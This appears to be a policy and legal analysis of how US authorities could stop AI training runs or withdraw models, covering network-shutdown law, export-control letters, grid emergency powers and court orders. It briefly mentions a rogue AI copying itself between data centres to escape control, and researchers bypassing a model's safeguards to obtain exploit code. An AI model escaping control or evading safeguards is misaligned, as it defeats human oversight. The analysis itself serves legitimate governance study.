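Suppose the president proclaims a threat of war and closes a data centre's external links on day 40 of a 90-day training run. If the whole run is in one building, it could well continue, because the chips exchange results over the internal network and developers can keep the training data and saved copies of the model on storage nearby.

Hardware fails often in a large cluster, but software can deal with most failures. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta's engineers reported 419 unexpected interruptions, only three of which required significant manual work. The developer would still need to get engineers into the building, because they normally supervise a run remotely.

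| What the order closes | Does the wire clause cover it? | Effect on the training run | Effect on users of models served there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the public internet | Very probably | Can continue with staff on site | Service stops |
| Private links to the company's other data centres | Probably | Stops if the run spans several sites | Some capacity may be lost |
| Links between the chips | Doubtful | Stops at once | Service stops for models that span several chips |
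| The chips | Probably not | Stops at once | Service stops |

Some training runs would fail if disconnected from outside networks, even if all their computers were in one building. A developer may stream data from elsewhere or rely on a remote system to check passwords. Later stages of training may require the model to use websites or software on other machines.

The power is therefore most effective at stopping a data centre from serving a model to users, and least effective at stopping training. It would be more useful for keeping a model from spreading, because thieves could not download the weights and the model could not copy itself to another data centre, though somebody could still carry the weights out on a disk. Cutting off the electricity would be a much more reliable way to stop the computation.

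### The 2010 bill

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and order protective measures at the most important power, finance and communications systems.

Critics already had reason to suspect a "kill switch", because an earlier bill from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe would have let the government order the disconnection of certain networks or websites, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that the new bill also authorized shutting down or limiting traffic on private systems. Lieberman added to the suspicion when he said on CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and "we need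 to have that here too", according to IVN's *Internet kill switch would pose a clear and present danger*.

The sponsors replied that the president already had a much broader power under section 706. Their fact sheet, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), stressed the new limits. Emergency measures would last 30 days at a time and need congressional approval after 120 days. The president would have to use the least disruptive means feasible and could not take over a company's systems. Owners could also propose alternative measures.

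The comparison was fair, since section 706 has no such time limit or requirement to use the mildest measure. But the fact sheet contained no promise to repeal section 706, so a president who wanted to avoid the new limits could presumably have used the old law whenever there was a threat of war.

The bill would have been a poor tool for stopping a dangerous AI model. It covered a system only if disrupting it would cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or severe economic damage, so it would not have covered a training run that was dangerous to continue rather than to disrupt.

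The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 24 June 2010, but the full Senate never voted on it. The sponsors were preparing to reintroduce it in early 2011 when Egypt's government shut down most of the country's internet access, which critics cited as an example of what the bill could allow.

### Five days in Egypt

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during protests against President Hosni Mubarak, most of Egypt's internet providers went offline within minutes of one another on the government's orders. Service returned on 2 February. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day, excluding lost business in industries such as tourism and call centres.

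Some Egyptians used landlines to dial foreign internet providers. Google and Twitter set up phone numbers where callers could leave messages for others to hear online. One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed connected for several days after the others went offline. The protests continued, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

These workarounds were good enough for news and short messages but would be nearly useless to a data centre. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 56-kilobit dial-up line would take about four and a half years.

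As Egypt's shutdown was ending, the American senators issued a statement denying that they wanted a kill switch. Free Press (2011), a media policy advocacy group, still objected to the bill's vague definition of an emergency and its weak checks on the president. The sponsors' 2011 version expressly ruled out shutting down the internet, but it did not pass either. Their 2012 bill contained no express emergency power. Opderbeck calls the removal "something of a ruse", because section 706 remained in force.

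Congress has not narrowed section 706 since. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, describes a later bipartisan bill that would have added limits and more oversight by Congress. The bill did not become law.

### A secret procedure for mobile networks

The US government has a procedure, Standard Operating Procedure 303, for shutting off mobile service in a particular area, partly to stop bombers from setting off explosives by phone. Officials developed it after the 2005 London bombings, when US authorities shut off service in several New York tunnels without much coordination. State officials can ask the Department of Homeland Security for a shutdown. A federal coordinating centre asks them questions to check that it is necessary, then notifies the phone companies.

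The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, requested the document in July 2012. It already knew from an official review that the procedure covered "commercial and private wireless networks", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security*. The department released very little of the document, and EPIC sued.

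A district judge ruled for EPIC in November 2013, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in February 2015. The dispute concerned an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. The appeals court held that the government did not have to identify the people at risk (Justia, *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS*, 2015) and that the exemption covered much, if not all, of the document. EPIC then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, without success.

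Secrecy about the details of a local phone shutdown makes some sense, since a bomber could plan around them. Secrecy would be harder to justify for an order against a data centre, because the operator would need to know in advance who could issue the order and how to restore service. The procedure covers only wireless networks, so it gives the government no obvious way to disconnect a large cluster.

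### Shutting down the whole internet

Some people have suggested shutting down the global internet as a last resort against an AI system that has escaped human control. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines this option, along with using an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion and deploying specialised AI tools. According to Vox's article on the paper, *How to kill a rogue AI*, the world has too many undersea cables and alternative routes for a global shutdown to be feasible.

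Section 706 applies only within the United States, so it would not solve that problem. Commercial models already run in many data centres, and an escaped model could copy itself to others before governments agreed on what to close. If officials acted while the model was still in one building, they would only have to disconnect that building.

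## Orders to stop a training run or withdraw a model

The US government has used export law, rather than any power over networks or chips, to force a company to withdraw a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the restriction as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

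### Eighteen days under export control

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Soon after the launch, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

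| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Commerce's letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models within hours |
| 26 June | A second letter lets "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

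The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the way the dispute ended suggests that the bypass was fairly narrow.

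Commerce eased the order in two stages. The second letter exempted the trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic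 also promised the government early access to its most capable models and some computing power for testing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the company had changed to address Commerce's concern about foreign users.

### The two legal grounds

Commerce used an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Wilfully breaching the requirement can carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

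Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce does not publish the letters and that they often precede a public rule. Earlier letters covered particular customers, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world.

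Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

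The emerging-technology ground suits a worldwide order better because it is not tied to particular countries. One example the statute gives of an interim control is informing a person that a licence is required. But this ground applies to technology that officials have identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. A challenger could question whether officials had completed that process for a three-day-old model.

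The military-intelligence ground has the opposite problem. A model that finds unknown software flaws would plainly interest a foreign spy agency, so Commerce had a factual basis for worrying about China or Russia. Commerce would find it much harder to explain why the same rule should stop a Canadian nurse from using Fable, or a British engineer from working on it in San Francisco. The government's best answer is that spies can pose as ordinary customers and Anthropic could not tell them apart.

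Both grounds also depend on a model being something Commerce can control. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. Commerce had tried to control model weights in a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, but it had never tried to control a model as such. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have been meant to cover chatbots.

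### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might be trying to control.

Weights are the easiest to defend as controlled technology, because anyone who has them can run the model. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A control on weights would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign employees, except permanent residents, but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

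Dangerous answers are also a plausible target. If Fable writes working attack code for a user abroad, that code could be information necessary for using a cyber weapon. But a recipe or a translated letter is not, so this argument supports a ban on particular outputs. To justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous outputs from harmless ones, which the parties disagreed about.

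Controls on access of any kind are the hardest to justify. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the department still had them on its website in June. An agency may change its interpretation of a law, but it cannot exercise a power that Congress withheld.

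In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce lacks this power today. The bill is useful evidence for a challenger, but it is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

No court settled these questions while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to cancel the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which probably left the court with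 little to decide.

### Why Anthropic could keep training

The June order concerned who could use two finished models. Training a model domestically is not an export, and the order did not prevent Anthropic from starting work on a successor.

The order could still have slowed that work. For two weeks it shut out foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that they might have included some of the people best able to fix the safeguards. A developer that uses its newest model to write code would also lose some of that help.

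Commerce could target a training run more directly by sending a letter about the unfinished model's weights. Foreign engineers would then need a licence to work with those weights. This would have a stronger legal basis than the ban on remote use, but a developer with enough American citizens and permanent residents on its staff could reassign them to the run and continue.

Anthropic warned that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the same standard to everyone. A developer that cannot sell its next model has less reason to train it, and eventually less money to do so. These effects would take months to change spending on compute, so they would not help officials who wanted to stop a training run this week.

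### What the executive orders and the accord require

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directed officials to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could also help officials choose those partners.

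The review scheme is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. Because that list includes development, officials could not cite the scheme as a basis for stopping a training run either.

But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore send the Anthropic letter without contradicting the order's text, even if doing so looked odd. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

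The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models narrowly, or 30 days was too short to find the problems. The review also happens shortly before release, which is late for catching dangers that arise during training.

On 29 September Trump signed another order, which tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that he signed an accord the same day with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

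- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord covers training but leaves any decision to stop a run with the company. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) quotes a line saying that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the document "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he had promised earlier that day never to stifle the technology's growth. Companies can hold back without an order. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before over safety concerns,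 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant "not training a model".

### Licensing without a licence

The two executive orders and the accord do not let an official force a company to submit a model or delay its release. Conner (2026) nonetheless treats the arrangement as licensing in practice in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. He argues this at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

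Conner's main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but restricted it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

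Conner also worries about secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Without public rules, he writes, a president could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's, or hold up a company's release while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead.

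Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion about the June order. Just Security, by contrast, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

Both arguments can be right, because a judge cannot block anything until a company goes to court. OpenAI accepted a delay of under two weeks rather than test the government's powers, and Anthropic negotiated. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. In one respect this was worse than real licensing, under which an applicant can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The description does not extend to training, because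 OpenAI had already finished the model when officials asked it to wait. Two cases in one month also do not prove that every later release needed approval.

### What a shutdown law would have to settle

Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if Congress sets up a fair and transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay published days before the June letter that such decisions be based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Conner wants a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly an override by Congress. He regards the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, and the FRONTIER Act as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. California published its own recommendations on 18 November.

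A law authorizing these orders has to define which developers it covers. A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply before a run starts. One based on abilities also covers small but dangerous models, but officials can apply it only once there is a model to test. During a run, they would have to test saved copies of the model, and the developer might not know what the finished model could do until late in the run.

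The law also has to specify who receives the order. A cloud company can turn off the chips, but it may not know what its customer is training. The developer can save the latest copy of the model before stopping the run. Sending the order to the developer first, and to the cloud company only if the developer refuses, would do the least damage.

A short pause costs money but rarely destroys anything. At $2.50 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $6 million a day, so a three-day pause while experts examined the model would cost about $18 million. That is a lot to pay for a false alarm, but not an absurd amount if officials have good evidence of danger. A fine would have to exceed $6 million a day to make ignoring such an order more expensive than obeying it. If a shutdown law borrowed the $100,000-a-day minimum fine from Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, a developer could pay about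 one-sixtieth of what it would lose by leaving its chips idle.

Review also has to be fast. The June controls ended before any court ruled on them, and a ban of several months might end a training run if the developer lost its lease on the chips. One solution would be for orders to expire after a week or two unless a judge extended them. An override by Congress would be a weak check because the president could veto the override.

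A compulsory shutdown tool could itself be a security risk. If officials could disable every frontier model remotely, a foreign intelligence service would have a strong reason to break into that system, and could use it to cut hospitals and banks off from the models they use during a crisis. A forged order might work just as well, and an insider could also abuse the tool.

Legislators could avoid much of the risk of a remote switch by instead requiring companies to be able to stop a training run or withdraw a model themselves. Officials would send an authenticated order to named staff at the company, at least two of whom would have to carry it out, and the company would practise the procedure regularly. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours on 12 June without any government-operated switch, even though they were also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company could still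 refuse or stall, which is a reason for large penalties and a second order to the cloud provider.

Customers also need to prepare. Greenberg Traurig warns that many businesses use a model indirectly, through sales or coding software that may switch to the newest version automatically. They could lose a service they did not know they depended on. No shutdown law could recall a model whose weights a developer had already published, because anyone with enough chips could keep running a copy.

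### Asking a judge to stop development

Courts can order a halt if someone brings a case that existing law supports. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

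The main advantage of suing under those laws is that a judge can forbid an unfair practice even if no other statute prohibits it. The companies would also find it hard to call the danger imaginary, since they have warned of it themselves. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The groups may be able to meet this test, because the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can do so by diverting staff time to counter the practice.

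It will be harder to persuade a judge to decide, under a general consumer and competition law, whether the country should develop frontier AI at all, because judges often leave such questions to legislators. A judge would find it easier to grant and supervise a narrower request, such as a pause on one training run until the developer completed a particular safety test.

Judges usually want evidence of serious and immediate harm before granting a temporary restraining order. They also normally require the plaintiff to put up security for the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. At $6 million a day for a single large run, full security would be far more than most nonprofits could afford, although courts sometimes accept a token amount in public-interest cases.

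### Powers available today

The table covers a run by a US developer on chips in the United States, as the law stood on 5 December 2026. The speeds are estimates of how soon an order could take effect once officials or plaintiffs had prepared their case. Both Defense Production Act powers depend on Congress extending the Act beyond 11 December. An is-informed letter is the quickest option and has recently worked against a finished model, but it is poorly suited to stopping a run. The allocation power comes closest to explicitly authorising a halt, because Commerce's rules mention orders to stop production, but it requires a real supply problem.

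| Power | Trigger | Speed | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Commerce finds a security risk in an export | Same day | A domestic run exports nothing, so a letter can at most exclude foreign staff |
| Allocation order giving a run no chips | A defence need that priority ratings cannot meet, and a written plan | Days to weeks | Switching chips off may not count as "allocating" them |
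| Rated order for the same chips | An approved defence programme needs them | Hours in an emergency, otherwise up to 15 working days | The supplier chooses which customers to displace |
| IEEPA order | A declared emergency over a foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property | Same day | An American run may have no sufficient foreign interest |
| Section 706 order | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Same day | It probably covers outside connections but not the chips |
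| Section 202(c) order cutting the power supply | The Energy Department finds an electricity emergency | Hours to days | The law is about electricity supply, not what customers do with it |
| Court injunction | A lawsuit with a recognised legal claim and evidence of serious harm | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a final one | No statute clearly makes training a frontier model unlawful |

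## Emergency powers over the electricity data centres use

Controlling the electricity supply may be the simplest way to control a computing cluster, because chips can't run without power. The US Energy Department has broad emergency authority over that supply and used it on data centres repeatedly in 2026. Those orders covered where data centres got their power, but not whether they kept computing.

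### What section 202(c) allows

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections, generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. He can do so in wartime, or whenever he determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". He may order whichever of these measures he thinks will best meet the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the grid operates.

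The statute's 90-day limit applies only to orders that may conflict with environmental rules, for example by letting a power station exceed its pollution limits. The department can renew these orders as often as it finds necessary. One order in 2023 covered four hours on each of two days, while a series of orders for two coal units in Virginia ran for almost 21 months. The department's use of the power has grown quickly. Of the 39 events for which it issued orders between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 began in 2025 or 2026.

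In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington cancelled a Department of Energy order that had delayed the retirement of a coal plant in Michigan. The court held that the department may act only on "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response", and that planned retirements were a matter for state regulators. The department nonetheless issued a new order for the same plant on 13 November, according to its *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

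A secretary who wanted to cut power to a data centre because of a dangerous model would have to rely on the words "delivery" and "other causes", and neither helps much. The causes listed before "other causes" all concern electricity, and a dangerous model on a well-supplied grid does not threaten the grid's reliability. The section lets the secretary require deliveries of power but does not mention forbidding them. In wartime the secretary would not have to find an electricity shortage first, so the government's argument would be somewhat stronger.

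### The October 2026 order

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., an area that includes the dense cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. On 11 October 2026 it asked the Department of Energy for an emergency order, and the department issued one the next day. The department's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) attributes the emergency to high demand while many power stations and transmission lines were out of service for planned work.

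The order ran from 13 to 16 October. It directed PJM to run certain power stations as needed. Those stations could exceed their environmental permits, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Operations Update* (2026). The order also let PJM direct backup generators to operate, but only as a last resort before or during a level 3 energy emergency. Rolling blackouts may occur at level 3, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026).

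A similar order from July, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), sets out the process in more detail:

1. Before requesting a level 3 alert, the grid operator must bring every available power station online and call on customers who have agreed to cut their use.
2. If that is not enough, PJM can direct large customers to start their backup generators or batteries, working through the local utilities.
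3. The equipment runs for as long as the emergency conditions last, plus time for an orderly shutdown.
4. PJM tells the department within a day which equipment it called on.

The July order exempted backup equipment that serves a critical need at places such as hospitals, defence sites, emergency call centres and water plants. A data centre that runs models for the military could try to claim the defence exemption, but the claim would be harder to justify if most of its customers were commercial.

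PJM's June request covered sites with a peak load of at least 50 megawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). Fifty megawatts is enough for about 36,000 H100s. In the same request, PJM (2026) asked that the order make clear that utilities could help bring backup power online, "including by disconnecting large loads" from the grid. The July order let PJM call on the utilities "as needed" but did not mention disconnection.

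PJM did not have to use the October authority on the two most difficult days. On 15 October, a day before the order expired, Souder (2026) wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* that PJM had not used that order or any of the year's eight earlier orders on backup power. PJM came close to using one on the evening of 2 July, when demand reached a record of about 168,000 megawatts. In October it relied partly on customers it pays in advance to reduce their electricity use.

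The emergency power could still free up a lot of electricity. PJM already serves about 11,000 megawatts of data centre load, roughly a tenth of the demand it forecast for 13 October. If all of those data centres had switched to backup power that day, they would have freed about as much capacity as eleven large nuclear reactors provide.

The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generation was used in Florida during a February cold spell, although the Congressional Research Service says the extent of actual use is unclear. The main harm to the public is air pollution, because many of the generators burn diesel. *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported in January that the orders could expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions.

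### Curtailment in Texas

The Department of Energy gave the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, the same kind of authority for four days in January 2026, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Texas also has a permanent state law for such emergencies, Senate Bill 6, which the legislature passed in 2025.

Senate Bill 6's rules for large customers apply by default to those with at least 75 megawatts of demand at a single site, though the Texas utility commission can choose a lower threshold. When a large customer connects to the grid after 31 December 2025, its utility must have the procedures and equipment to cut the customer's power during forced blackouts. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt from this requirement. Large new customers must also disclose substantial backup generation. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used the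 reserves available through its market, it can have those customers either run their generators or reduce their demand.

A 75-megawatt data centre could power about 54,000 H100s, slightly more than the number that would have triggered a cluster report under Biden's 2023 order. The Texas law therefore covers new frontier-scale clusters but would miss many data centres large enough to serve a model.

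The Texas law can stop computation at a site without enough backup power, but probably not for long. If a blackout idled 100,000 rented chips for four hours, the lost time would cost $1 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. The developer would also lose any training progress made since it last saved a copy of the model, and some time restarting. As with section 202(c), officials could use the law only in a real grid emergency.

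### Why leaving the grid need not stop computation

When a data centre loses grid power, batteries usually carry the load until its generators start. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres, drawing about 1,500 megawatts, to switch to their own power almost at once. The computers kept running, but grid operators had to deal with a sudden surplus of electricity. Officials who disconnected a large cluster without warning could cause the same problem.

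How long a data centre can run without grid power depends mostly on fuel. A 100-megawatt site with diesel generators that burn 270 litres per megawatt-hour would need about 650,000 litres a day, or some 19 tanker loads. A site with two days' fuel in its tanks could finish a short training job, and with regular deliveries it could continue much longer.

| What officials do | Who has to act | Effect on computation | Possible legal basis |
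|---|---|---|---|
| Order the site onto backup power | Data centre operator | Continues if the backup covers the whole load | Section 202(c), in a grid emergency |
| Cut the grid connection | Utility | Continues until the fuel runs out | Texas law, or arguably section 202(c), in a grid emergency |
| Cut the connection and divert diesel deliveries | Utility and fuel suppliers | Probably stops within days | An added fuel allocation under the DPA, if diesel is scarce |
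| Turn off the servers | Data centre operator | Stops at once | A court order against the operator |

Not every AI data centre has full backup power. An operator may reasonably buy less of it for training than for serving customers who expect answers at any hour, since a training run can resume from a saved copy. At such a site, a power cut would stop training first, while cutting the outside network would stop service to customers first. Some sites also generate their main supply with their own gas turbines, so disconnecting them from the grid might change very little.

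### A court order instead of a power cut

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed study of whether officials could cut off a dangerous AI system's electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. It cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. It also finds that it is unclear which laws would apply and which institutions would carry out an order.

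Their paper concerns data centres that serve models rather than those that train them. Serving takes much less computing power, so the sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to identify. A training run on 100,000 chips would be easier to find, but the operator's backup power and the gaps in the law would still be obstacles.

Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic route to a shutdown if companies will not act voluntarily. They consider cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop", mainly because a utility controls only the line into the building, while the operator controls the servers, batteries and generators. A judge could also order the operator to turn off one customer's machines without affecting those of a hospital or bank in the next room.

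A court order takes time and requires someone with a legal claim to seek it. The Energy Department can act much faster, but only in an electricity emergency. It answered PJM's October request in a day. Congress could create a separate power with a suitable trigger, but Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to carry out the decision. A shutdown law such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would need to cover the operator's generators as well as the utility's supply.

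### Using emergency powers to supply data centres

The government has put more effort into getting electricity to data centres than into taking it away. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to identify power stations critical to the grid and use every available legal authority, including section 202(c), to keep them open. The department has since issued orders delaying the retirement of plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the grid operators had asked for these orders.

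The department's case rests on a July 2025 study, which projected that US demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, including 50 from data centres. In its low-supply scenario, the expected hours of shortage rose from 8.1 a year to 817. The department used this figure to show how much AI growth the grid could not support without more power stations and lines, and did not expect operators to let such shortages happen.

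That is a reasonable argument for building more capacity but a weak one for an emergency order, because section 202(c) fits a heat wave next week much better than a forecast for 2030. In its own 1981 rules, the department expects utilities to solve long-term problems themselves, and the September court ruling supports that view.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is better suited to slow problems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, an executive order in March 2026 let the Energy Department "directly engage in contract allocation for energy needs" under Title I. By that account, the order covered which orders and supplies come first, as well as finance. The department already had Title I authority over energy itself. But under the 2012 order on the DPA, the Commerce Department held a related power over the equipment and services needed to increase energy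 supplies, while the Energy Department decided which of them were critical. The March order probably let the Energy Department use Commerce's power directly.

If the department gave a priority rating to transformers for a new power station, the station might open sooner and supply a nearby cluster. But a data centre developer waiting for transformers from the same factory could get them later.

In a separate step on 20 April, Trump signed determinations that let the Energy Department use section 303, one of the Act's Title III funding powers, in five areas: grid equipment, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and baseload power, and petroleum. The grid determination matters most for data centres because US manufacturers cannot make enough transformers and circuit breakers. The Federation of American Scientists expects the determination on large energy projects to exclude wind and solar,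 because it is based on an earlier emergency declaration that cited "intermittent" supply as a problem.

The determinations did not come with money. When they appeared, the Federation of American Scientists identified three possible sources:

- whatever remained of $1 billion that Congress had provided for the Act in 2025, some of which the Pentagon may already have committed to a deal with the minerals company MP Materials
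- the Pentagon's DPA request for 2027, nearly all of which depended on Congress passing a special budget bill
- $375 million that Congress had given the Energy Department for transformers and other grid equipment, which it could probably spend only on supporting work such as planning

The clearest spending commitment since then has been the petroleum refinery funding announced in October. New transformer factories would take time to build even if the grid determination were fully funded.

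## How other states could direct computing capacity

US officials can reach the owners of most of the world's AI chips with a handful of orders. Other governments have to rely on the factories, data centres and companies on their own territory. Their emergency laws vary widely, with the European Union's main law covering chip production, Britain's covering almost anything for 30 days at a time, and China's letting officials requisition equipment directly. Taiwan matters because its factories make most of the advanced processors that data centres elsewhere need.

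### The EU's crisis stage for chips

The European Union adopted its Chips Act in September 2023, after the shortage of 2021. The Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, emergency powers that it can use only during a "crisis stage". Two conditions have to hold:

- Serious disruption to the supply of chips, or to trade in them, is causing significant shortages.
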